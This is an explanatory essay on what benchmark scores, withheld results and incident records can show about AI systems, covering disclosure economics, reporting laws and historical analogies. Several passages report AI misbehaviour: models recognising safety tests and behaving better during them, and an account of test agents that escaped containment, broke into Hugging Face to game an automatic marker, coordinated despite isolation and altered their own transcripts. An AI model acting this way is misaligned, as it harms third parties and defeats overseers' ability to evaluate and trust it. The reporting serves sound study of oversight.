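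Epoch has begun to review benchmarks for faults of this kind. In October 2026 it passed one, found three flawed, and could not judge four others because too little information about them was public.

A model's score also depends on the instructions, tools and number of attempts that testers give it. Researchers call the effort to get a model's best performance elicitation, and without enough of it, a score may be far below what the model can do. Reed and colleagues examined safety reports on leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and found that none fully described the elicitation. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether a low score on, say, a biological weapons test is reassuring.

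Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the best result on the Remote Labor Index has risen from 2.5% to 15.8%, by Claude Fable 5, with 8.3% for Opus 4.8 and 6.3% for GPT-5.5. These models also ran with better software. While one agent did the work, another acted as a demanding client, opening the files, comparing them with the client's instructions and sending the work back until it approved the result or the budget ran out. 新智元 reports that the budget limit for each project was $150 for Fable 5 and $50 for the others.

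Some of the rise therefore comes from better tools and larger budgets, and nobody can tell how much without running the older models with them too. If those models did much better with a critic checking their work, the original 2.5% partly reflected how the testers had set them up.

### Models that outsiders cannot test

Public scores also leave out models that companies have built but not released. In October 2026 Alman and Vassilevska Williams published *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP*, which refuted two standard assumptions about how fast a computer can solve certain problems. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Researchers had assumed that the time needed grows essentially as the square of the list's length, but the proof lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992. According to a note by Vassilevska Williams, an internal Anthropic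 model produced the proof, and the two researchers then simplified and strengthened it. Linford (2026) reports in *Quantum proof marks a threshold as Anthropic's pace doubles* that a research system using an unreleased Anthropic model had proved an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing by its third day.

The proofs these models have produced show, without any benchmark, that they can do original mathematics. But readers can't tell from a proof how many other problems the model failed to solve, or whether it could write a decent report for Epoch.

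An employer choosing a product can ignore models that are not for sale, but a government that wants to know what AI can do should treat the best public score as a minimum, because at least one company has used stronger models before the public could test them.

### Comparing scores with results at work

Since tests can err in both directions, researchers need to find out whether people get more done with a higher-scoring model. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a small trial of this kind by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR randomly assigned participants to work with Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. Each participant had eight hours of their own working time to speed up the same program, which gives an AI model extra training. People using Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked about 1.8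 times as fast.

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the Fable 5 group had better programmers, although some luck is always possible in a pilot. The result fits the Remote Labor Index, on which Opus 4.6 scored about 4% and Fable 5 roughly 16%, with a different set-up. So the model with the much higher score did help people more in this trial. The trial cannot show how much either model helps compared with working without AI, because every participant had an AI model. The task was also very easy to score, since anyone can time a program, and Fable 5's advantage might be smaller for work that needs taste or judgement.

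Scores are a poorer guide for choosing between two leading models. GPT-6.2 Astra and Fable 5.2 are roughly level on Epoch's index, but Fable 5.2 did much better at Epoch's work. On GDPx, which also uses realistic professional tasks, Kan and colleagues found that GPT-6.2 Astra came first, despite being weak at software engineering. Both tests may be right, because a company that designs chips and a research group that writes reports need different things.

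The index can hide such differences because it is an average. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* splits it by subject and reports that GPT-6 Astra was ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it on software engineering, by 164 to 167. (Epoch later put both overall scores slightly higher.) A software company that chose by the overall score alone would have picked the model that scored lower on software engineering.

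The case that scores overstate ability is therefore strongest for open-ended work that has to meet a client's or employer's standard, and much weaker for well-defined problems. The calculations in *TheoPhysEval* are real research tasks that might take a world expert up to a day, and GPT-6 Astra solved nearly all of them for less than $3 each on average. The test is very close to that part of a physicist's job. Somebody still has to decide which calculation is worth doing, and that is more like the tasks on which Epoch's models did badly.

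The argument that scores understate ability is strongest when a result is low and the testers have not described their methods, or when it concerns what the leading companies can do rather than what they sell. It cannot account for all of the poor results at work. In Epoch's test, the models had tools, a workspace and the background information a new employee would get, and people graded the results by hand. More attempts or a critic might have raised the scores, but better software may not fix a model's inability to tell which of its own findings matter.

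### What a high, low or missing score can support

A high score is good evidence that a model can do tasks like those on the test, under similar conditions, as long as it had not already seen the answers. The score supports handing over a whole job only if the job consists of such tasks. An employer with other kinds of work would do better to try the model on a few recent assignments and have the usual reviewers grade the results. Epoch did this with its charts and found some work it could automate.

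A low score shows that a model failed under the conditions of the test. As with a search that finds no bamboo, the result counts against the model only to the extent that a capable one would have done better. If a software fault cuts off every answer, every model fails, and the low scores are no evidence against any of them. Anyone who relies on a low score, for example to argue that a model is too weak to be dangerous, should be able to show that the testers tried hard to get a higher one.

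A missing score is weak evidence about a model unless the reader knows why it is missing. If the benchmark is saturated, testers have probably stopped running it, and a new leading model would most likely do well. If the task is expensive to mark, perhaps nobody has run the test. The developer may also have run it and withheld a poor result. Because these explanations suggest different things about the model's performance, a reader who fills the gap with an average of its other scores is guessing.

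## Why it matters that people choose what enters the AI record

A well-made wooden spear rots about as fast as a clumsy one, but a company can look at its AI model's test score before deciding whether to publish it. Much of the public evidence about AI was therefore chosen by someone with an interest in how people would read it. Benchmark scores in a launch announcement are the clearest example. Incident databases are a mixed case, because outsiders compile them but companies hold much of the evidence.

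### Gaps that depend on the missing value

In 1976 the statistician Donald Rubin worked out when researchers can safely ignore the reason some of their data are missing. Statisticians now usually distinguish three situations. Suppose 100 AI models average 50 on a test.

- Scores are missing completely at random if the loss has nothing to do with the models. If a disk failure destroys half of the scores, the rest will still average about 50.
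- Scores are missing at random if the loss depends only on something that researchers can see. Suppose 60 models come from large companies and average 60, while 40 come from small companies and average 35. The large companies publish every score, and the small ones publish one in four, whatever it is. The published scores average 56.4, but counting each small company's score four times brings the average back to 50.
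- Scores are missing not at random if the loss depends on the missing score itself. If the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100 and developers withhold everything below 50, the published scores average 75. Nothing in those scores tells a reader how much to subtract.

How to classify the loss of wood depends on the question. If an archaeologist wants to know what share of tools were wooden, the missing tools are missing because of the property being counted. The loss is much less of a problem for studying how well people worked wood, since well-made and badly made spears in the same mud have similar chances of lasting.

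The more important difference is that decay follows physical rules, which researchers can study by burying wood and digging it up again. A developer's rule for withholding scores is usually private, can change from one product to the next, and may depend on what the developer expects readers to conclude.

### Witnesses in spite of themselves

Historians have long worked with authored records. In *Apologie pour l'Histoire ou Métier d'Historien*, which he was still writing in 1942, the French medievalist Bloch divided historical evidence into voluntary and involuntary testimony. Herodotus's history is voluntary testimony, because he wrote it so that people would remember great deeds. The kitchen scraps that a prehistoric lake-dweller threw into the water to keep the hut clean are involuntary testimony, and so are the texts that ancient Egyptians put in tombs for the dead to recite and only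 the gods to hear.

Bloch called such people "témoins malgré eux", or witnesses in spite of themselves. The historian Arthur Marwick similarly distinguished "witting" from "unwitting" testimony. *Marwick on Witting and Unwitting Testimony* explains that these words describe the intentions of the person who made a document, so one document can contain both kinds.

Bloch thought historians increasingly trusted involuntary evidence. He asked who would not prefer a few secret diplomatic papers or confidential military reports to all the newspapers of 1938 and 1939. Public evidence about AI includes both involuntary and intentional evidence.

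| Evidence | Why people produced it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Score in a launch announcement | To attract customers and investors | The developer chose which tests to report |
| Risk section of a financial report | To inform investors and limit legal liability | It may omit harms that cost the company nothing |
| Server log | To run and repair a system | It covers only what engineers decided to record |
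| Internal email shown in court | To get a colleague to do something | Lawyers chose which emails to show |

Logs and court exhibits are usually better evidence of a failure than announcements, because the people who produced them were not trying to impress the public. They can still be wrong. Bloch pointed out that people forged papal documents and lied in business letters, although not to fool later historians. Employees who expect a lawsuit may also choose their words more carefully, which makes their emails more like public statements.

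Authored documents can also contain evidence their writers didn't intend to give. Bloch thought at least three quarters of early medieval saints' lives were useless as biographies, but he valued them for what they reveal about how people lived and thought at the time of writing. Similarly, a launch announcement is a poor guide to a model's weaknesses but good evidence of what the developer thinks customers want.

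### What readers can infer from silence

A withheld score can be informative if readers know it exists. Suppose every developer has tested its model, and the scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Developers cannot fake a score, publishing costs nothing, and each developer wants readers to think as highly of its model as possible.

If readers assume that developers who don't publish score 50 on average, every developer who scored above 50 will publish. Those who stay silent then average 25. Once readers realise this, everyone above 25 will publish, and the average among silent developers falls to 12.5, then 6.25, and so on. In the end, only a developer with a score of zero has nothing to gain from publishing.

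Economists call this unravelling. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each published a version of the argument in 1981, and Smith gives a short proof in *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*. Let P be the score that readers assume for a developer who doesn't publish. Everyone with a score above P publishes, so the silent developers all have P or less. Their average must then be below P, unless P is already the lowest possible score. Readers who judge silence correctly must therefore assume the lowest score.

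Unravelling stops earlier if publishing has a cost, such as giving useful information to competitors. Let T be the score at which a developer is indifferent between publishing and staying silent, and let c be the cost, measured in points. The silent developers average T/2, so:

T − c = T/2, and therefore T = 2c

If publishing costs the equivalent of 10 points, developers with less than 20 stay silent, and readers treat silence as a score of 10.

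### When some developers have no score

Unravelling also stops if readers cannot be sure that a silent developer has anything to publish. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, examined why managers withhold information such as earnings forecasts, which would affect a company's share price but not its future earnings. In his model, as Smith explains it, some managers have no information and cannot prove it, so managers with bad news can hide among them.

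Suppose that only half of 1,000 AI developers have run a test. The untested models would also have scores spread evenly from 0 to 100, and publishing is free again. The cut-off, T, follows from four steps:

1. The 500 developers without a score are silent, and their models would average 50.
2. Of the 500 with a score, those below T are silent too. There are 5T of them, and they average T/2.
3. The average for all silent developers is (500 × 50 + 5T × T/2) / (500 + 5T).
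4. A developer with a score of exactly T gains nothing by publishing, so T must equal that average.

This gives:

T = (25,000 + 2.5T²) / (500 + 5T)

T² + 200T − 10,000 = 0

T = −100 + √20,000 ≈ 41.4

Developers whose models score below about 41 don't publish, and readers assume a score of 41 for any model without a published result. About 293 developers publish, and their scores average 70.7, compared with 50 for all 1,000 models. Readers who understand the situation are right about the unpublished group as a whole, but they can be badly wrong about individual models. They underrate the untested models by almost nine points on average, and they assume 41 for a model that scored 5.

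A small amount of doubt is enough to hide many bad scores.

| Developers without a score | Cut-off for publishing, and value of silence |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1% | 9 |
| 10% | 24 |
| 50% | 41 |
| 90% | 49 |

Because the scores are spread evenly, the cut-off equals the percentage of tested developers that withhold their scores. If just one developer in 100 has no score, 9% of the others can withhold theirs.

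Readers of AI benchmarks often cannot tell why a score is missing. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) compared published results for Indian models with those for leading models elsewhere and marked many scores "not reported". The developer might not have run the test, might have kept the result private, or might have considered the test irrelevant, and Agarwal and Jain could not tell which from the public record. Of 12 organisations that the Indian government selected for support, only Sarvam AI had published results in several of the areas they studied.

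The same review shows why the figure of 41 can be very wrong. Sarvam's best model scored 90.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the leading foreign models had no reported score. The theory assumes that developers have a reason to withhold a score only when it is weak, which isn't true of a saturated benchmark like this one.

Companies also publish bad news more often than these models predict. Smith suggests that managers may want a reputation for openness or fear a lawsuit if they wait. OpenAI, for example, published how often its AI models gave undesirable replies in difficult conversations about self-harm, although the same figures showed newer versions doing much better.

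### How people read silence in experiments

In laboratory games, people tend to be too trusting when others withhold information. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), some participants chose whether to reveal private information to others, who then had to guess what it was. The senders revealed good news and withheld bad news. Many guessers were not suspicious enough of silence unless they received repeated feedback on their guesses. The senders predicted those guesses accurately on average, and how much they withheld was closely related to their predictions.

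Readers who treat silence as an average score make their worst mistake when every developer has a score, which is when silence should make them most suspicious. In the developer example, suppose readers always treat silence as a score of 50, so every developer with a score below 50 stays silent. If every developer has a score, the silent ones average 25, and readers overrate them by 25 points. If only half have a score, the silent group averages about 42, and readers overrate it by only about eight points.

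A company can also mislead people by publishing one good result out of many. Suppose a strong model passes any given benchmark half the time and a weak one passes 10% of the time. A reader initially thinks a model is equally likely to be strong or weak, then sees one pass. If the company ran only one benchmark, the chance that the model is strong rises to 83% (0.5 / 0.6). If it ran 50 and reported one pass, the chance is still about 50%, since even a weak model would almost certainly pass at least one.

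In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) tested how people handle these two problems. A sender learned whether a hidden state was high or low and received some grades, each from A to D, with good grades more likely in the high state. The sender could show the reader one grade in some versions of the game and up to three in others. The reader then guessed the chance that the state was high, and the sender earned more when the guess was higher.

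Readers allowed for selection, but not enough. When they saw a single A, their average guess was 82% if the sender had only one grade and 64% if the sender had picked it from 50.

| What the reader saw | How far guesses were too high, on average |
|---|---|
| The sender's only grade | 5 points |
| Nothing, from a sender with one grade | 10 points |
| One grade chosen from 10 | 12 points |
| One grade chosen from 50 | 10 points |

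Hiding a grade and choosing the best one caused errors of similar size, but choosing was much more common. Senders with a single grade hid it in 168 of 495 rounds. Those with 50 grades hid them all in only two of 540, because they nearly always had something good to show. When senders showed three grades, readers' guesses correlated with the truth at 0.59 if the senders had only those three, but at 0.15 if they had chosen them from 50. A rule requiring senders to show three grades would therefore have had little effect on those who had 50.

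Some senders passed up the chance to mislead, often showing poor grades when the state was low even though they earned considerably less as a result. This made the evidence more informative than the theory predicted. Companies may be less scrupulous because they have much more money at stake. The readers in the experiment also knew how many grades the sender had, while people who read a launch announcement rarely know how many tests the developer ran, so errors could be larger outside the laboratory.

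Publishing one result may not make people more suspicious about the results left out. In the experiment reported in *Disclosure and Conditional Reasoning*, senders had several attributes they could reveal. The senders expected that revealing just one would make readers more sceptical about the rest, but it did not. If customers behave the same way, a company can publish its coding score and withhold its safety score without making them more suspicious about safety.

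A good reputation can make it easier to withhold information. *When Public Signals Backfire* describes an experiment in which readers received public information related to what the sender knew. The more favourable this information was, the less senders disclosed and the more favourably readers interpreted their silence. Readers could end up knowing less than they would have without the public information. Similarly, readers might view a missing safety result more favourably if the AI developer places high on a popular ranking.

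An article on VoxEU, an economics website, concludes that policymakers should help customers "to understand the sound of silence". For benchmarks, publishing a list of the tests that each developer ran would help, even without the scores. Readers could then see which unreported tests had been run and how many results each developer had to choose from.

### What companies tell investors about AI harms

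Companies registered with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) have less freedom to stay silent. They must describe the risks that a reasonable investor would consider important, and they may be liable for misleading statements. *Whose Risks Count?* uses their reports to find out which AI harms they warn about.

The team collected 9,001 incidents from the AIID, AIAAIC and the OECD monitor, along with 18,229 filings from 328 companies. It used AI models to sort the incidents and the warnings in the filings into the same 24 types of risk. For 1,901 incidents, a company involved had filed suitable reports before and after the incident. The team checked whether those reports warned of the incident's type of risk.

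| When the company warned of this type of risk | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

The gaps depend on the type of harm. The filings covered the type of risk involved in 67% of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but in only 2% of harms to society, such as disinformation and the concentration of power. In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and filings by Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned of that type of risk. That same month, changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%, but no filing covered that type of risk.

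Companies that warn about more types of risk will match more incidents by chance. To allow for this, the team shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year. By chance alone, 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms would have had a prior warning. The actual figures were 62% and 1%, so chance cannot explain why warnings about social harms are so rare.

The study does not prove that companies hid anything. Filings exist to inform investors, so a harm that never costs the company money has no obvious place in them. The researchers therefore treat a missing warning as an absence of disclosure and accuse no one of breaking the law. A company's size may also affect what it discloses. Amazon had warned of the relevant risk before only eight of its 150 incidents, perhaps because no single incident was large enough to concern investors in such a big company. Tesla,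 which depends much more on its driver-assistance systems, had done so before 93% of its incidents.

The figure of 50% also depends on what counts as a match. A general warning that a company's AI might make mistakes can count as covering a specific failure, so the true coverage is probably lower. But if a warning about any kind of AI harm counted, only 26% of the incidents would have lacked one. The study leaves out companies that were not registered with the SEC, including OpenAI, which was linked to more incidents than any registered company except Alphabet.

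Warnings have become much more common. The share of incidents without one fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, although harms to society remained almost entirely absent from the warnings. But companies reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents (1.7%) in their filings as having happened. An incident database that relied on such reports would be nearly empty, so the record depends heavily on journalists and other outsiders.

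### Records that change when people use them

People who write records can respond to how others use them, whereas an archaeologist's methods can't affect how wood decayed 300,000 years ago. *Whose Risks Count?* describes an example from computer security. Companies' warnings about cyberattacks used to be associated with later breaches, so they gave investors some idea of which companies were at risk. After the SEC issued guidance on such warnings in 2011, companies began to include them whether or not they were especially exposed. The association weakened, so investors could learn less from each warning.

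Benchmark scores can lose their value in the same way when developers tune models to a popular test, as Meta did for Chatbot Arena. The test's designers can write a new one, but developers can tune models to that too.

An AI model may also behave better in a safety test than it would with a real user if it recognises the test. Researchers have found that some models can distinguish tests from ordinary use, perhaps because a scenario is artificial or resembles a known benchmark. Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that detected official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Engineers wrote that software deliberately, but a language model could learn similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it.

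Suppose a model does something harmful in 1% of real conversations. It recognises 80% of test conversations as tests and does nothing harmful in them, but it behaves as usual in the other 20%. Testers will measure a harm rate of 0.2%, a fifth of the real one. Running a million tests instead of a thousand will make that estimate more precise but won't correct the error.

Test recognition also weakens the case for trusting logs over announcements. A complete and accurate log of a safety test shows what the model did, but if the model recognised the test, the log is poor evidence of what it does outside tests. Logs of ordinary use avoid this problem as long as the model does not mistake that use for a test.

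### Choices in the archaeological record

People shaped much of the archaeological record too. The archaeologist Schiffer distinguished the natural processes that form a site, such as decay and erosion, from cultural ones, such as discarding, burying and looting objects.

Bronze, for example, lasts well, but people could melt down a broken axe and reuse the metal. During the Bronze Age they also buried hoards of weapons, tools and ornaments, and put other pieces into rivers and bogs. Much of the bronze we have today survived because someone deliberately took it out of use. Some hoards were probably offerings and others stores of scrap metal, so hoards are a poor sample of what people used every day.

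People also choose what goes into graves. A sword in a grave shows that the mourners thought it belonged there, but it is weaker evidence that the dead person ever fought with it. The mourners may have wanted to impress their neighbours, just as a company wants to impress its customers. But they were not trying to influence archaeologists, so their choices are less of a problem for questions they never thought about, such as where the metal came from.

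Archaeologists also choose what enters their record. Early excavators often kept fine tools and threw away plain flakes, and a dig that turns up nothing remarkable is less likely to be published. In the second case, the result itself affects whether it gets published, as it does when an AI developer withholds a poor score.

In rare cases the evidence is fake. In October 2000, the Japanese newspaper Mainichi Shimbun secretly filmed the amateur archaeologist Shinichi Fujimura burying stone tools at Kamitakamori, in northern Japan, where his team had announced finds supposedly about 600,000 years old. Fujimura confessed to planting tools, and the Japanese Archaeological Association later rejected the early finds from well over a hundred sites where he had worked. He had unintentionally left evidence of the fraud on some of the tools, where streaks of rust from modern farm equipment indicated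 that they had come from ploughed fields.

Fujimura's hoax lasted about two decades, partly because the finds were what many people hoped to see. It shows that people can mislead as deliberately with stone tools as with press releases. But Fujimura had to bury his tools one at a time and risk being caught, whereas a company can distort the record just by not publishing something. Withholding is also harder to detect, because it leaves no fake object to examine.

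### AI evidence that disappears through neglect

Some gaps in the AI record are unintentional. Engineers may never have set up a log, or a system may delete old files automatically to save space. For 865 of its 1,901 incidents, *Whose Risks Count?* had to use the date under which a database listed the event, because the records did not report when the harm began. Such gaps are more likely to result from hurried record-keeping than from an attempt to protect anyone.

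Missing test settings are a similar case. Independent testers have little reason to flatter a model, yet they also left out most of the details that Reuel and colleagues looked for. Concealment would be a more convincing explanation if only developers had omitted them.

Whether a document survives can depend more on who held it than on what was in it. Bloch advised anyone writing the history of a French village to start by finding out who its lord was in 1789. Peasant communities rarely kept archives, so most of the older documents came from the lord. If the lord was a church, the revolutionary authorities had confiscated its papers along with its land, and the papers had probably survived in a public archive. The history of AI may depend on similar accidents, such as whether a company that closes down sells its servers or wipes them.

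Neglect and concealment can be hard to tell apart. A company that expects its logs to be embarrassing may decide to keep them for only 30 days, and the policy will look routine. The best clue is which records are missing. Neglect is a reasonable explanation if a company loses records of successes and failures equally often, but not if only the failures are missing.

Whether a record was withheld or never made affects what anyone can do about the gap. Bloch noted that after Austerlitz, Napoleon could find out what a regiment had done by asking one of its officers for a report. Historians can no longer do that, but people who study AI often can, because the engineers are still alive and the companies still have many of their files. A company can also still publish a score it has withheld. Bloch's other example was a customs office that failed to record the goods passing through in November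 1942. By December, it would be practically impossible to work out November's trade. Logs that no one kept can't be retrieved either.

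## How withheld AI records can be recovered

Governments, courts and outside researchers can demand a test result or incident log that an AI company has withheld, as long as a copy still exists. Some laws now require companies to report serious failures before anyone asks. These laws define serious failures differently, and the reports go to officials rather than to the public.

### What the reporting laws cover

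| Law | Who must report | Who receives the report, and when | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of the most powerful general-purpose models | The EU's AI Office, without undue delay | No requirement to publish reports |
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, such as those for hiring or credit | National regulators, within 15 days, or sooner for deaths and disrupted infrastructure | No requirement to publish reports |
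| California's SB 53 | Developers of the largest models | The state's Office of Emergency Services, within 15 days | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large developers of such models | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, within 72 hours | Annual reports by that office |

The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The imagined credit-scoring model that marks down certain postcodes could therefore fall under Article 73 if it operated in the EU. But its provider has to report only after finding a link, or a likely one, between the system and the harm, and a provider that never compares scores across postcodes won't find one.

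California's definition is much narrower. A loss of control over a model counts only if it causes death or injury. The other categories are injuries resulting from the theft of a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. In July 2026, AI agents hacked another company while OpenAI was testing them. The state said that this did not meet the reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

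The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls compulsory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, also supports the approach but recommends that California make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. The law's threshold excludes the best-known AI incident of the year, which is good evidence that the government does not yet receive enough information.

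### How the Hugging Face break-in became public

The company that the agents hacked was Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit security flaws, and the agents got out of the isolated test environment. OpenAI's technical report gives these dates:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 June | An alert leads OpenAI staff to unusual activity by agents in an earlier test, but they let the test continue |
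| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the break-in |
| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether its own data is safe |
| 19 July | A monitoring tool alerts OpenAI to suspicious activity on its own systems |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds evidence that its agents were involved |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces this publicly |

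The public therefore learned of the break-in from its victim, Hugging Face. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that an AI agent system had carried out the whole intrusion, but the company did not know which model the system used. It had reconstructed the events from more than 17,000 entries in its own logs.

Those logs also helped OpenAI. Its alert on 19 July showed no connection to Hugging Face. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them because of the break-in, and that its own investigation had found the address of an OpenAI server. OpenAI might have worked out what had happened without this help, but nobody can know whether it would then have told the public.

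OpenAI released the details gradually. On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its security team had discovered the activity internally, but did not say when. Fortune (2026) reported that AI executives were demanding a fuller account. A few days later, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) compared Hugging Face's new 23-page report with OpenAI's latest update. OpenAI published a 37-page report on 26 August. In it, the company disclosed the June alert, which its July statements had not mentioned, and acknowledged that early signals could have led to a faster response. It still left out the exact prompt given to the agents, as Forlini (2026) noted in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*.

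### What the outside investigators added

Two staff members of METR and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' records. They took no payment. They published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) on the same day as OpenAI's report.

The investigation changed the explanation of why the agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI had said in July that the agents wanted the answers to the test. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, and that they broke in mainly to learn how the automatic marking worked so they could make their answers look legitimate. OpenAI's August report still described the break-in as an attempt to steal solutions. The motive matters because hiding the answers more carefully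 would do little to stop agents that are trying to fool the marker.

The team also found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had been communicating, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model and 5% on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use. The OECD's incident monitor entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), names only GPT-5.6 Sol. A researcher who used such entries to count incidents by model would attribute this one to a model that only about 5% of the agents ran on.

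OpenAI first gave the team about 285 transcripts, which are records of what individual agents did and thought. Staff had picked them by searching for signs of the intrusion. This sample could not be used to estimate what share of agents joined in, because nearly all the agents in it had. OpenAI later ran a simple search for agents that had used the shared message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were also in the first set. The team revised its report substantially as it received more data.

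The investigators could then measure how much was missing, which is rarely possible with AI records. They picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched their collection for the agent that had sent each one. They estimated from this sample that the agents in the collection had produced well over 95% of the board's activity. Some transcripts had gaps, so the collection contained a little over 90% of that activity. The method works because the messages and the transcripts are two separate records of the same events.

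Some of the records were also false, because the agents had experimented with altering their own transcripts to deceive the automatic marker. At least 96 transcripts contained altered entries. All the alterations the team found were small, obvious tests, but it could not rule out subtler ones. The team also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the material, because there was far too much for three people. The team caught the model making mistakes, and acknowledged that a model that had taken part in the incident might give a misleading account of it.

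OpenAI set the dates under investigation and could remove any non-public information from the published text. The team reported one such removal, concerning how the company had trained and used the research model. The investigation did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards worked or whether the incident belonged to a wider pattern. METR has argued for broader investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs, which could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

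### How liability discourages record-keeping

No one can demand a record that a company never wrote. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, Sean McGregor (2026), who founded the AI Incident Database, argues that the law discourages companies from cataloguing incidents, because doing so documents harm, which people must establish before they can sue for damages. A candid internal account of what went wrong could become the plaintiff's best evidence, so the companies that understand their failures best have the most reason not to describe them.

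McGregor's main example is a March 2026 trial in which a jury ordered Meta and Google to pay damages over social media addiction. About 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending the outcome. He adds that many companies do collect complaints, bug reports and other material that serves some of the same purposes, without using the word "incident". His argument is plausible, but he gives no figures on how many records companies avoid making, and nobody outside the companies can say.

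He advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing liability. This could make products safer, but it would add little to the public record.

McGregor advises governments to begin with security incidents. Officials and companies have shared information about software vulnerabilities for decades, and both sides generally see the benefit. Collecting evidence that could make powerful companies pay damages is politically much harder. He thinks governments could move on to other harms once they have experience with security. A security scheme would have suited the Hugging Face break-in, but it would not cover harm from a biased lending model, a kind of harm that incident databases already tend to miss.

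Two bills in the US Congress take different approaches. H.R. 9333, the AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act, would have the National Institute of Standards and Technology run a voluntary reporting programme. The bill would also support a national database, according to a summary by the House Science Committee Republicans. Representative Deborah Ross and two colleagues introduced the bill on 18 June 2026, and the House referred it to its science committee. If both chambers don't pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

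The other bill, H.R. 9477, would make reporting mandatory. PYMNTS reports that companies would have seven days to tell the Commerce Department about certain dangerous incidents, including attempts by a model to evade human oversight. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* adds that fines could reach $2 million per violation and that the reports would not be public.

### What lawsuits and public pressure bring out

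Confidential reports may help regulators, but outsiders can't use them to check a company's account or judge whether the regulator acted on it. Hugging Face's public notice, by contrast, advised users to replace their access tokens and prompted OpenAI to call Hugging Face for the first time.

Lawsuits can compel companies to hand over records that no reporting law covers, because American courts can order each side to produce relevant documents. In the 1990s, for example, lawsuits made cigarette companies surrender internal papers on smoking and health, and the University of California, San Francisco now keeps millions of these documents online. Prosecutors can obtain AI records too. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported that Florida opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI after authorities read the ChatGPT logs of a man accused of a university shooting.

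A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI after the Hugging Face break-in, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General. California sued the company on 16 November, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents" (The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, 2026). That number calls for caution because a prosecutor has an interest in a high count and the news report does not explain what qualified as an incident. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singled it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified. A trial would let lawyers for both sides examine the evidence behind the figure, but much of that evidence may stay private if the parties settle.

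McGregor could be right about liability even if lawsuits reveal a lot. Suppose a company with no fear of lawsuits writes 1,000 internal incident reports and publishes ten. Under threat of lawsuits, it writes only 400, but courts make 40 of them public. The public sees four times as many reports, but the company's engineers have 600 fewer to learn from. Whether that is better overall depends on how much the engineers would have done with the missing 600.

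Requiring companies to keep certain logs would reduce this conflict, since a company could no longer protect itself by recording nothing. Employees can also reveal what a company has left out. SB 53 protects some whistleblowers, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to Winshell (2025) in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

### Confidential reporting in aviation

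Supporters of AI incident reporting often cite aviation, which protects people who admit mistakes. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood an instruction about when to descend. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

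The Aviation Safety Reporting System began in 1976 to fill that gap. It works in four steps:

1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other worker sends a report to the space agency NASA, which cannot punish anyone.
2. NASA's analysts read it and remove names and other identifying details.
3. They warn the aviation authorities about urgent hazards and add the anonymous report to a public database.
4. If the authorities learn of the mistake from another source, they normally waive the penalty, provided that it was unintentional and the person reported it within ten days. Crimes and accidents do not qualify.

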